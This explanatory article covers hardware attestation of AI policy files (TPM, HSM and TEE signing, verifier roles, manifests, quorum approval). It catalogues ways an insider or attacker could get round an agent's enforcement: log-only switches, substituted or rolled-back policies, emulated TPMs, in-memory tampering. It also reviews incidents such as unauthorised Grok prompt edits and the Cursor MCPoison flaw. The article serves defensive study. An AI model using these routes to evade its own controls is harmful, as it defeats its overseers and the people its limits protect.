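# Hardware Attestation of AI Policy Files: TPM and HSM Signing and the Audit of the Attestation Chain

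## What an AI policy file is and how hardware can vouch for it

An AI policy file specifies what an AI system may do. It can contain rules for the tools an agent calls, the configuration of a guardrail (a filter on a model's inputs or outputs), or a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any user message). Organisations review and approve these files, but the system follows the copy that a server loads, perhaps months later and on a machine the approvers never touch. Hardware attestation provides evidence about that copy. A chip or processor signs a record of what the machine loaded, and someone elsewhere compares the record with the approved version.

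Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. Its rule file allows refunds up to 200 euros, and larger claims go to a member of staff. An insider with access to the server changes 200 to 2,000 and restarts the agent. A friend of the insider then complains about a lost parcel worth 1,900 euros, and the agent pays. Because the edited rule permits the payment, the agent has neither malfunctioned nor been tricked, and the log records the payment as permitted.

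Real products work in much this way. In the Amazon Web Services tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, developers write a file named `refund_policy.cedar` in Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. The file permits a refund when `context.input.amount < 1000`, in dollars. Developers then test it with a request for $500, which should go through, and one for $2,000, which should not. Adding a zero to the 1000 would raise the limit tenfold.

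### What counts as policy

Someone could loosen the agent's limits without changing the number in the rule file. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Library Configuration Overview* describes a guardrail configuration as a whole folder. The main file names the model, gives general instructions much like a system prompt, and lists the active checks. The folder can also hold prompts for those checks, documents in which the model looks up facts, and Python code that a review of the main file alone would miss. Some of that code defines functions that the checks call, and some runs once at start-up.

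Thresholds are also part of the policy. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* uses an example rule that blocks a message when a classifier's confidence that it is violent exceeds 0.7. The operator later lowers this threshold to 0.65. Raising it to 0.99 would leave the rule in place but make the rule nearly useless.

The same page documents two switches named LOG_ONLY. One applies to a single policy, so that the system evaluates it and records the outcome without enforcing it. The other applies to the connection between the policy engine and the gateway, the service through which the agent reaches its tools. While it is on, "no policy can deny a Gateway action". If an insider turns on the second switch, the policy file stays the same byte for byte, including its 200-euro refund limit, and the engine still computes a refusal for a 1,900-euro refund, but the gateway allows the refund.

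The list of approved tools and the code behind each one also need checking. If someone replaces the refund tool with a version that pays ten times the stated amount, the engine approves 200 euros and the customer receives 2,000. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work across organisations, therefore compares the model, the system prompt and each tool with approved versions before the agent runs.

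### Where the policy engine sits

The policy engine is the program that reads the policy file and decides whether each action may go ahead. In Amazon's product it sits at the gateway, outside the agent's own code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the gateway as intercepting every request before it reaches a tool. When an agent proposes a refund of 1,900 euros, for example, the gateway holds the request while the engine compares the amount with the rule. The engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a single matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions.

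*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the same arrangement but calls it a reference monitor, an older term from computer security. The monitor builds a description of the proposed action, queries the engine, and never releases an action that the engine denies. The route from proposal through check to execution is the enforcement path.

Placing the engine outside the agent helps against a customer who hides instructions in a complaint. Those instructions may lead the model to request 1,900 euros, but they cannot change the engine's numerical comparison. The placement does much less against someone who can change the engine or its file. *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation language for agents, has machine-checked proofs for its core, but requires that the monitor and the route to the tools be protected from modification. The proofs depend on this protection and do not provide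 it, and it is what the shop's insider attacks.

A system prompt is a weaker kind of policy because no engine checks the model's actions against it. The model usually follows the prompt, but evidence that a server loaded the approved prompt does not show that the model followed it.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns any input, from one line to a whole disk, into a 256-bit number. The same bytes always give the same number, but changing 200 to 2,000 in a file gives a quite different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) use "measurement" to mean the hash of a program, a configuration file or another part of a system.

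Anyone can compute a hash, so an insider who edits the file could also replace the old hash with a new one. A digital signature ties the hash to the holder of a private key. The holder keeps this key secret and uses it to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly those bytes. The insider can still edit the file but cannot produce a valid signature for the edited version without the private key. One signature can also cover several hashes. *KNOX* (2026), a hardware-assisted sandbox for generative models, signs the hashes of a policy together with those of the user's prompt and the regulations behind it, so that nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy.

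The checker must still establish whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. The signer's key may need its own certificate, and this certificate chain continues up to a root key that the checker already holds and accepts without further proof. The root key would normally belong to the shop for the refund policy, and it belongs to the manufacturer for a chip. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026), an engineer's account of the practice, explains that a TPM arrives with a built-in key and a certificate from its maker.

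Signing and attestation cannot show whether a policy file does what its signers intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds stay at "$500 or less", but its rule permits amounts below 500. The rule therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, and signing the file would leave that error in place.

Hashes also don't help much when the suspect machine does its own checking. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* computes the hash of the system prompt inside the process that runs the agent, and produces no signed report. It explains that a signature would add nothing in its simulation, where no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. The shop does have an untrusted party, and someone who can edit the rule file on a server can often edit the program that checks it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, writes of self-reports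 that "the witness is also the suspect", so the evidence has to come from something the insider cannot rewrite.

### TPM, HSM and TEE

Three kinds of hardware can supply signatures for this purpose, and they do quite different jobs.

| Hardware | What it protects | What it signs | What its signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted platform module (TPM) | Its own keys and the measurements it stores | A report of the measurements from one machine | Whether other software measured the right file, and what programs did afterwards |
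| Hardware security module (HSM) | An organisation's signing keys | Whatever an authorised person or system submits, such as the hash of a new policy | Whether any server ever loads that policy |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Code and data in use, against the machine's own operator | A report of what the processor loaded into the protected area | Files that the code fetches later without measuring them, and anything outside the area |

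Bartock and colleagues class the TPM as "a special type of HSM", since both protect keys, but their signatures mean different things. An HSM's signature on a policy means that the organisation approved it, while a TPM's signature means that a particular server recorded certain measurements. The HSM signature on the 200-euro file can therefore be valid even if every server in the company is running the 2,000-euro one.

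A TPM stores measurements in registers that software can add to but not overwrite, and signs a report of them, called a quote. It is passive, so another component has to hash the policy file and pass the result to the TPM. If that component hashes the wrong file, the TPM will sign the wrong hash. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, cautions that a TPM "cannot control the software that is running on a PC".

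That limit matters most after start-up. Wisehart restricts the guarantee to a machine's state at boot and leaves later attacks to other tools. The Swiss NCSC, the country's cybersecurity agency, goes further and argues that the effort may outweigh the benefit, because a TPM secures the environment only until unknown software runs, which it considers inevitable. This objection is stronger for an office computer than for a server that starts from one fixed image and does one job. It becomes somewhat stronger for the server if the agent writes and runs its own code there.

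A TEE shields software while it runs. The processor isolates an area of memory, usually by encrypting it, so that even an administrator of the machine cannot read or alter its contents. A confidential virtual machine extends this protection to a whole virtual server. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) states that a typical TPM provides data integrity only for keys, whereas a TEE provides it for the data and code in use. The consortium exists to promote TEEs and presents its comparison as typical rather than universal, but this difference follows from how the two technologies are designed.

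Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried this with a real agent. They ran a guardrail and its configuration inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud, and the TEE signed a measurement of the program along with a hash of each response. In ten trials they altered a line of the guardrail's code, and each time the measurement no longer matched. They also warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. Their own test supports the warning, since the content filter they ran found only 54 percent of the unsafe material.

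### Who checks the evidence

A signed report is useful only once someone examines it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, supplies the usual vocabulary for this. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, but it is an informational document rather than a standard. It defines roles and messages but does not specify a protocol.

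The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself, here the server with the refund agent's policy engine. The verifier judges the evidence by comparing the reported measurements with approved reference values. It also relies on endorsements, which are statements in which a manufacturer vouches for its hardware. The relying party acts on the verdict. For the shop, this could be the payment service, which would refuse refund requests from any server without a favourable result.

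Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a verdict and shows it to the payment service. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the payment service, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model is convenient because the server can reuse the verdict, but a reused verdict may be out of date.

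RFC 9334 allows one machine to hold several roles. Giving the agent's server several roles would be a mistake for the shop, since the insider would then control both the evidence and the verdict. The verdict must also grant or withhold something. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that attestation has no effect on security when results go into a log that nobody reads.

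### Eight links in one claim

The shop wants to be able to say "this approved policy governs this agent now". That claim depends on eight separate facts, and the insider needs only one of them to be false. The table names each of these links and shows how a refund of 1,900 euros could get through if that link alone failed.

| Link | What has to be true | How the refund gets through otherwise |
|---|---|---|
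| Approval | The right people signed these bytes | The insider gets the 2,000-euro file signed along with routine changes |
| Coverage | The measurement includes everything that affects decisions | The rule file is intact, but an unmeasured switch puts the gateway in log-only mode |
| Same bytes | The engine uses what the machine measured | A script hashes the approved file, and the engine then reads a different one |
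| Gate | Nothing runs until the check passes | The verifier reports a mismatch while the agent goes on paying |
| Mediation | No action goes round the enforcement path | The agent holds a password for the payment system and calls it directly |
| Match | The measurement equals the approved value | The insider adds the altered file's hash to the list of reference values |
| Currency | The evidence and the policy version are both current | The server presents last week's evidence, or loads an old, validly signed policy with a higher limit |
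| Key | Genuine hardware signed the evidence | A program imitating a TPM signs whatever measurement the insider chooses |

The hardware helps with some of these more than others. It cannot determine whether the right people approved a limit, and mediation depends largely on how the shop sets up its network and who holds the payment credentials.

Sokolov tested match and currency with a TPM emulator that signed measurements together with a nonce, a random number that the checker supplies so that nobody can reuse old evidence. When Sokolov changed the measurement that stood in for the AI model, the signature remained valid but the values no longer matched. When Sokolov replayed an old quote against a new nonce, the freshness check failed.

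The experiment also shows what happens when the key link is missing. Software produced every valid signature in it, and the simple verifier accepted the good quote because it did not check a manufacturer's certificates. Sokolov states that the result is a demonstration on emulated hardware. A production verifier that also skipped this check would accept quotes from an emulator on the insider's laptop.

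## How a policy can be swapped or altered

The insider at the shop changed one number in a file, but other kinds of interference would make the agent pay the same 1,900-euro refund. They fall into four groups:

- Substitution puts another whole file in place of the approved one. The insider might load the policy that the shop wrote for wholesale customers, with a limit of 5,000 euros.
- Tampering changes bytes inside the approved file, as when 200 becomes 2,000. It can happen on disk or in the server's memory.
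- Disabling leaves the file intact but turns off blocking. The engine reads the rule and refuses the refund, and the money goes out anyway.
- Bypass leaves the file intact but unused. The refund reaches the payment system by a route on which no engine checks it.

A hash comparison catches both substitution and tampering, since each produces a hash other than the approved one. A server that checks only signatures would reject the edited file but load the wholesale policy, because that policy carries the shop's valid signature. Such a server would also allow rollback, in which the insider restores an older signed version of the refund policy.

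Some cases are borderline. An insider might leave the approved file alone but change the setting that specifies where the engine finds its rules. It is more useful to call this substitution than bypass. Although nothing reads the approved file any more, an engine still checked the refund, but against the wrong rules, and the remedy is to measure the bytes that the engine actually reads. An insider who rewrites the engine to permit everything has disabled the policy, even though every switch is still set correctly.

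If a customer persuades the agent to pay ten refunds of 190 euros, nobody has tampered with the policy. The engine applied the approved file correctly all ten times, because the rule has no limit per customer. Attestation would confirm that the server loaded that rule.

Disabling enforcement is easy to miss because products offer it as a normal setting, as AWS does with its LOG_ONLY switches. PyPI's *cMCP* is a developer preview of a gateway that checks agents' tool calls inside a TEE. In enforcing mode, the gateway blocks a refused call. In advisory mode, it logs the refusal and forwards the call, and in silent mode it forwards the call without logging the refusal. Enforcing is the default, but the sample configuration for new users selects advisory. The gateway's signed record contains a hash of the policy files, but the mode is set in a separate configuration file, so the hash is the same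 in all three modes.

### Who can reach the file

The refund policy goes through several steps before it governs a payment. A developer writes the limit and saves it in a shared repository, where a colleague reviews it. Someone signs the approved version. A release system copies it to the server or into a database, and the engine reads it into memory and checks each refund against it.

An outsider usually gains write access near the start of this route, at the repository or the database, and a contractor's stolen password may be enough. This attacker can change the stored file but does not control the server that runs the engine, so an ordinary signature check on that server can still stop the altered version.

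A rogue administrator controls the server, and so can edit the file after approval, switch the gateway to log-only mode, and replace the program meant to detect such changes. The cMCP page on PyPI adds that anyone who holds a signing key in ordinary software can construct a valid-looking audit log after the event. This would let the shop's insider hide the refund as well as obtain it.

Code suppliers have a different kind of access. The shop probably did not write its policy engine, and the engine uses other people's libraries. A flaw or malicious update in the engine or a library could turn a refusal into a permission in memory without changing the policy file. Measuring the engine would expose a version the shop had never approved, but not a malicious official release, because the shop would normally get the new reference value from the same supplier as the code.

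Malware below the operating system can interfere with a policy even after it has been loaded into memory. Servers contain small processors that run their own software, called firmware, and some of these processors can access the main memory. Security tools that run in the operating system may be unable to monitor them. An attacker with physical access to the chips has further options, which mostly affect whether the signing key is genuine. If an agent has write access to its own settings, anyone who can steer the agent may also be able to change its limits.

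### Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt

The best-documented cases of insiders changing an AI policy come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

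Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system worked, since xAI lets users read its prompts. That reading is generous, because users found the line only after it had begun to affect answers. They found it because it was a plain English sentence in a prompt that many people look at, whereas nobody outside the shop reads its refund rules.

A more serious change followed on May 14, 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including a question about business software. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. The change directed the bot to give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It promised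 to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

As in February, the public noticed the change first. xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review. A reply generated by Grok attributed the change to "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who edited its prompt.

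Whether hardware attestation would have revealed these changes depends on how a prompt's hash gets onto the list of reference values. If a hash could be added only after a second person had signed the prompt, the measurement from xAI's servers would not have matched the list, and the alarm could have sounded before the first strange reply. But prompts change often, and it is convenient for a release system to add each new hash automatically. Such a system would have added the unauthorised prompt's hash too, and every server would have passed. It is unclear from xAI's account which arrangement is closer to its own.

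Attestation could also strengthen xAI's remedy of publishing its prompt on GitHub. Outsiders can read the prompt the company says it uses, but they have to trust that the servers load the same text. A signed measurement containing the published prompt's hash would let them check.

Grok's next scandal shows that reviewers can approve the exact words of a system prompt and still be surprised by the result, a limit that no improvement to the review process can remove. In July 2025 the chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. If xAI's reviewers had approved that directive, attestation would have confirmed it on every server. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand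 their system prompts", so reading a prompt is a less reliable way to predict its effect than reading a 200-euro limit.

### Approval by name in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. A project can contain a configuration file that lists outside tools for the assistant, each with a name and the command that starts it. The file uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. When Cursor found a new entry, it asked the user to approve the entry.

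In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor attached this approval to the entry's name and ignored its contents. Someone with write access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change the command under the same name. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's machine without asking again, and repeat it each time the colleague opened the project. Their employer, the security company Check Point, called the flaw MCPoison. Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), adds that an attacker could edit the file directly on the target's machine.

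The researchers found the flaw by examining what happened to an approval after the file changed. Check Point told Cursor on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fix on July 29. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. Tenable, another security company, reports no exploitation before the disclosure.

Hardware attestation would not have helped with Cursor's original design. A TPM could have recorded the altered file's hash, but Cursor stored only the approved name, so it had no approved hash to compare it with. Cursor fixed this flaw by tying approval to the file's contents, which required no special hardware. Attestation becomes useful when the attacker can also alter Cursor itself so that it no longer requests approval.

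The shop could make the same mistake at a larger scale. If its verifier accepted any file called `refund_policy`, or any file from the approved repository, the server would send correct evidence of a 2,000-euro limit and the verifier would accept it.

### Prompts in a writable database

In 2026 the security company CodeWall used an autonomous AI agent to break into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, in less than two hours the agent found 22 entry points that required no login, then used a flaw in the handling of database requests to gain full read and write access. The database held 46.5 million chat messages and 95 system prompts.

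CodeWall explains that those prompts determined how Lilli answered questions, which guardrails it followed and what it refused to do. About 43,000 consultants relied on the answers. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with one request, without changing any code or releasing a new version, but does not say that anyone did. The Decoder writes that nobody would have noticed, because changed prompts leave no traditional traces. That is probably too strong, since a database can log its own changes and users noticed when Grok's prompt was changed, although a small shift in financial advice would be much harder to spot than Grok's outburst about South Africa.

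Attesting the server alone would not have revealed such a change. The server would have started with the same programs as before and fetched the new prompts afterwards, so its measurements would have been identical. The audits of WhatsApp's private AI service describe the same gap, in which a system loads configuration after it has been measured. To close the gap, the server has to hash each prompt as it arrives and compare the hash with an approved value.

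A signature on each prompt would provide most of the protection needed against an attacker who controls only the database. That attacker cannot produce the signature, and the server can refuse a prompt that lacks one. The hardware is for the harder case in which the attacker has also reached the server and can switch off the signature check.

In August 2026, researchers exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software to make a lasting change to a model's behaviour, and NVIDIA then patched the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

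### Changes in memory after the check

All of these changes began with a stored file or record, or with the software around the model. In October 2026 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, partnered with NVIDIA to demonstrate an attack on a model that was already running (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*). The researchers remotely altered the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in memory.

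In a demonstration with two questions, reported by 何 (2026) in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium said that such an attack would take under a minute and that users would see no sign of it.

The demonstration changed weights, not a policy, but the same access would allow an attacker to change either. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes a passage from Eclypsium's report that lists system prompts among the things a privileged component can alter in memory after verification. The report calls the result an "integrity gap" between what the machine loaded and what is producing the answers. In the shop's case, the file on disk would still contain 200 and its hash would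 still match, while the engine compared refunds with 2,000.

The attack has demanding conditions, which *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) lists from CNN's reporting. The attacker needs access to either a data processing unit (a network card with its own processor) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer that lets staff manage a server remotely). Certain protections on the server must also be off. NVIDIA responded that strong controls on memory access block this route. Eclypsium says these controls work only as well as their configuration, which does not really contradict NVIDIA. Two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

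Other evidence suggests that an attacker could meet the access condition. NVIDIA's security team separately took control of a management controller and used it to enter the server's operating system without any user's credentials. Secure Boot, which blocks start-up software that lacks an approved signature, was off on that machine. The team adds that an attacker could have used the controller to turn it off anyway, unless a password protected the firmware settings. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in a widely used management controller to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Cybersecurity News reported that it was the first such flaw on the list.

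Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) concludes that compromised firmware can weaken or bypass the policy enforcement above it. Eclypsium sells protection against this problem and has a reason to stress it, but the conclusion follows from how the machines work, since a policy engine cannot enforce a limit correctly if the firmware beneath it can rewrite that limit.

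A TPM's report would not reveal such a change, because nothing measures the policy again after it loads. Attestation can still reveal the conditions that allow the attack. If the machine measures its security settings as it starts, a verifier can refuse a server with Secure Boot or the memory protections turned off. The encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine is a more direct defence.

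Geller (2026) reports Eclypsium's view that the host machine, including its operating system and drivers, is the easiest target. The shop should therefore worry about an ordinary administrator's password before the network card.

### When the insider gets the change approved

An insider who can obtain a real approval needs no hardware to defeat the whole arrangement. Suppose the insider proposes an update to the refund policy that includes the new limit of 2,000 euros among forty small wording corrections. A tired colleague reads only the first page and signs off. The HSM signs the file's hash, the release system distributes the file, and every server produces genuine evidence that it is running the approved policy.

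Attestation then helps the insider, because a server that still has the 200-euro file fails the check, and the staff who investigate will replace the correct limit with the wrong one. The record of who signed which version may help to identify the insider later, but it does not stop the payment.

The table sets each attack against the link that it breaks. It assumes that the verifier runs somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

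| Attack | Kind | Link it breaks | Would hardware evidence reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider hides the new limit among routine edits and a colleague signs it | Tampering before approval | Approval | No, the evidence confirms the new limit |
| A supplier's official update makes the engine permit everything | Disabling | Approval | No, if the shop accepts the supplier's reference value |
| An outsider rewrites a system prompt in a database | Tampering | Coverage | Only if the server measures each prompt as it loads |
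| An administrator turns on log-only mode | Disabling | Coverage | Only if the measurement includes the switch |
| Malware changes the limit in memory after loading | Tampering | Same bytes | No, though it may reveal that protections were off |
| An administrator starts the agent despite a failed check | Any | Gate | Yes, but the agent pays anyway |
| An insider uses the payment system's password directly | Bypass | Mediation | No |
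| An administrator edits the limit on disk before loading | Tampering | Match | Yes |
| An administrator loads the wholesale policy | Substitution | Match | Yes, if the reference value is specific to the refund agent |
| A collaborator changes the contents under an approved name | Tampering | Match | Only if approval covers the contents |
| An administrator restores an older signed policy | Substitution | Currency | Only if the verifier knows which version is current |
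| An administrator sends reports from an imitation TPM | Any | Key | Only if the verifier checks where the key came from |

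## Signing an approved policy with a hardware security module

A valid signature on the refund policy shows that someone or something able to use a particular private key signed exactly those bytes. The signer could be the finance manager or malware on the finance manager's laptop. The signature does not show that the signer read the file, that 200 euros is a sensible limit, that any server has loaded the file, or that the shop has not replaced it since.

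The mathematics is the reliable part. The harder work is deciding what the signed bytes cover and who can obtain a signature.

### One policy, two hashes

Suppose the shop keeps the limit in JSON, a common text format for settings. Here are two versions of the file:

```
{"limit": 200, "currency": "EUR"}
{"currency":"EUR","limit":2e2}
```

Both files set a limit of 200 euros, since 2e2 is another way to write 200, and a policy engine would treat them alike. But their entry order, spacing and number format differ, so SHA-256 gives them unrelated hashes, and a signature on the first file is not valid for the second. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a text editor tidies the spacing or a database stores the values and writes them out again.

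The usual remedy is a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same data. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the entries of each object by name, leaves lists in their original order, and writes every number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. Both versions above come out as `{"currency":"EUR","limit":200}`, so they have the same hash.

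Repeated names can still cause trouble, because some programs keep the first value and others the last. If a file contains `"limit": 200` and, further down, `"limit": 2000`, a reviewer's screen might show 200 while the engine applies 2,000. RFC 8785 forbids repeated names, but this helps only if the signing program rejects such a file instead of silently dropping one of the entries. Very long numbers can also change, because the scheme stores them at limited precision. In the RFC's example, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. A refund limit is too short for this to matter, but a long account number on a list of blocked customers could change into someone else's. The RFC recommends writing such numbers as text.

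Much of an AI policy is not JSON. Cedar rules, Python code and system prompts have no canonical form like JSON's, and even changing a space in a prompt may change what the model does. The simplest design is to hash each of these files exactly as it is, list the hashes in a JSON manifest, and canonicalize only the manifest.

### What the manifest should contain

The refund agent's manifest might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

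```
{
  "format": 2,
  "system": "refund-agent/production",
  "version": 41,
  "expires": "2027-03-31",
  "files": {
    "refund_policy.cedar":   "5d1e...",
    "gateway_settings.json": "c07a...",
    "system_prompt.txt":     "90b3...",
    "tools.json":            "e4f8..."
  }
}
```

The signature covers the gateway settings because they include the log-only switch. The version and expiry date help prevent rollback, provided the server has a counter and a clock that the insider cannot turn back.

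One signature on the manifest then covers all four files. When the agent starts, a small program called a loader does the following:

1. It parses the manifest and rejects it if it is malformed or repeats a name.
2. It checks that it supports this manifest format and that the manifest is for this system.
3. It verifies the signature.
4. It hashes every policy file, and stops if a hash differs, a file is missing, or the folder contains a file that the manifest does not list.
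5. It passes the bytes it has just hashed to the policy engine.

Rundgren and colleagues require any application that uses their scheme for signatures to perform the first three checks and abort if any of them fails. The check for unlisted files matters because some guardrail software runs any code it finds in the configuration folder at start-up.

The loader must also verify the signature with a pinned public key, one that the shop built into the loader. If the loader accepted a key that arrived with the policy, the insider could sign the 2,000-euro version with a new key and supply the matching public key. An administrator could still replace the loader or its pinned key, so the machine must measure both as well as the policy.

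### Approval by several people

An HSM can require several people to agree before it uses a key. AWS describes this quorum authentication as requiring at least M people out of a group of N. Thales' *Quorum Policies* explains that a dishonest employee must then either find collaborators or take over several people's credentials.

In Amazon's CloudHSM service, the quorum can apply to a single key. According to AWS, the key's owner sets the quorum size when generating or importing the key, and it cannot exceed the number of users with access to that key. AWS's *Generate a signature with the RSA-PKCS-PSS mechanism in CloudHSM CLI* documents the signing command. If the key's quorum is above one, the person running the command must attach an approval file with colleagues' signatures.

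The same command accepts either the full data or just its hash. An HSM that receives only a 32-byte hash cannot distinguish a 200-euro policy from a 2,000-euro one, so the approvers have to read the files and compute the hash themselves, on a computer the insider does not control. The command also takes the data and the approval file as separate inputs, so before relying on the quorum, the shop should find out whether its approvers are authorising a particular hash or just one use of the key. If they are authorising just one use of the key, the insider could collect approvals for a harmless update and then submit a different hash.

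An administrator who can change passwords alone might bypass the quorum by taking over two approvers' accounts and approving the file as both of them. CloudHSM has a separate quorum for administrative tasks such as creating users, changing passwords and altering quorum values. According to AWS, once this quorum is on, an administrator who tries to create a user alone gets an error. The HSM described in Securosys' *Authorization policy* likewise has separate rules for using a key, changing the key's rules, and blocking the key in an emergency. If signing takes three people but changing the rules takes one, that person can change the rules and then sign alone. Securosys also requires the owner to choose this kind of protection when creating the key, so an organization that doesn't will need a new key to add it later.

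None of this ensures that anyone reads the file. A quorum of five tired colleagues would miss the new limit among the forty wording corrections and approve the file as easily as one would.

### Showing that the key is in the HSM

An HSM is meant to keep the private key inside and let only signatures out. The shop can check this with key attestation, in which the HSM signs a statement about one of its own keys. Manufacturers use different formats, and Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules*, propose a common one. It is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Four of its fields, which come from an older industry standard, bear on whether a copy of the key could exist elsewhere:

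| Field | What it records | Value the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | Whether anyone can export the key now | No |
| Never extractable | Whether export has been impossible for the key's whole life | Yes |
| Sensitive | Whether the HSM refuses to release the key unencrypted | Yes |
| Local | Whether this HSM generated the key, as opposed to importing it | Yes |

Checking only the extractable field is not enough, because someone could have copied the key before export was disabled. An imported key poses a similar problem because the HSM has no record of what happened to it before import. Google Cloud's *Verifying attestations* explains how to read the extractable and local fields for keys in its own HSMs. Certificates from both Google and the HSM's manufacturer support the attestation. Microsoft Azure's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes a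 similar arrangement, with certificates from Microsoft and the manufacturer Marvell. The manufacturer's certificate is useful because the customer is partly trying to check on the cloud provider.

Key attestation gives much better evidence of where a key is held than of who can use it. The draft by Fiset and colleagues defines eight standard fields for a key, and none of them records a quorum, although manufacturers can add other fields. An auditor may therefore have excellent evidence that the policy key has never left the HSM and still need to check separately how many people must take part in signing.

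### FIPS 140-3 levels

Buyers usually judge the device itself by FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for hardware and software that handles cryptographic keys. Of its four levels, Level 1 requires approved algorithms and ordinary production-quality parts. A Level 2 device must also show when someone has tampered with it, for example through seals that break. A Level 3 device must respond to tampering, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the case, and must identify each operator individually. Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* says Level 4 adds "robust physical protection designed to resist advanced attack attempts". Azure lists its managed HSMs at Level 3.

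NIST is phasing out the previous version, FIPS 140-2. Under the schedule in its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all remaining 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list in September 2026. Existing systems can keep using devices with those certificates, but according to Keyfactor, US agencies should not include them in new purchases. The listing does not mean that the devices have become unsafe.

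An HSM's attestation can report that it is running in FIPS mode at a given level, but Fiset and colleagues caution that this is only a setting. A manufacturer may offer the mode on a model that no laboratory has tested, or a device certified to Level 2 may run in a mode consistent with Level 3, so the buyer also has to look up the device's FIPS certificate.

The choice between Level 3 and Level 4 probably matters little for the refund policy, because the higher levels mainly protect against someone who can physically tamper with the device, and the threat at the shop is an insider with a login.

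### Adobe's signing server

In September 2012 Adobe disclosed that two malicious programs carried valid Adobe signatures. One of them extracted password hashes from Windows. Adobe kept its signing keys in HSMs in secure facilities and confirmed that nobody had extracted the key, according to iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*.

The attackers obtained signatures without extracting the signing key. They had broken into a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs and has access to the signing service. They then requested signatures "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software", according to Brad Arkin, Adobe's director of product security and privacy (SiliconANGLE, 2012). The server did not meet Adobe's own configuration standards, and Adobe had not caught this when setting it up.

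The shop is in the same position if its release system can call the HSM without human approval. The insider submits the hash of a manifest for the 2,000-euro policy, the HSM signs it, and every later check succeeds. FIPS level and key attestation make no difference, because the key never leaves the HSM.

Requiring approval from a quorum of people would block this, provided each approval covers one particular hash. That would be hard for a software company that builds programs many times a day, but a refund limit might change twice a year. The shop should therefore use a separate key for policies that the build server cannot use. The unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt are a good reason not to let the release system sign system prompts automatically, even though staff will want it to.

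### The Secure Boot policy of 2016

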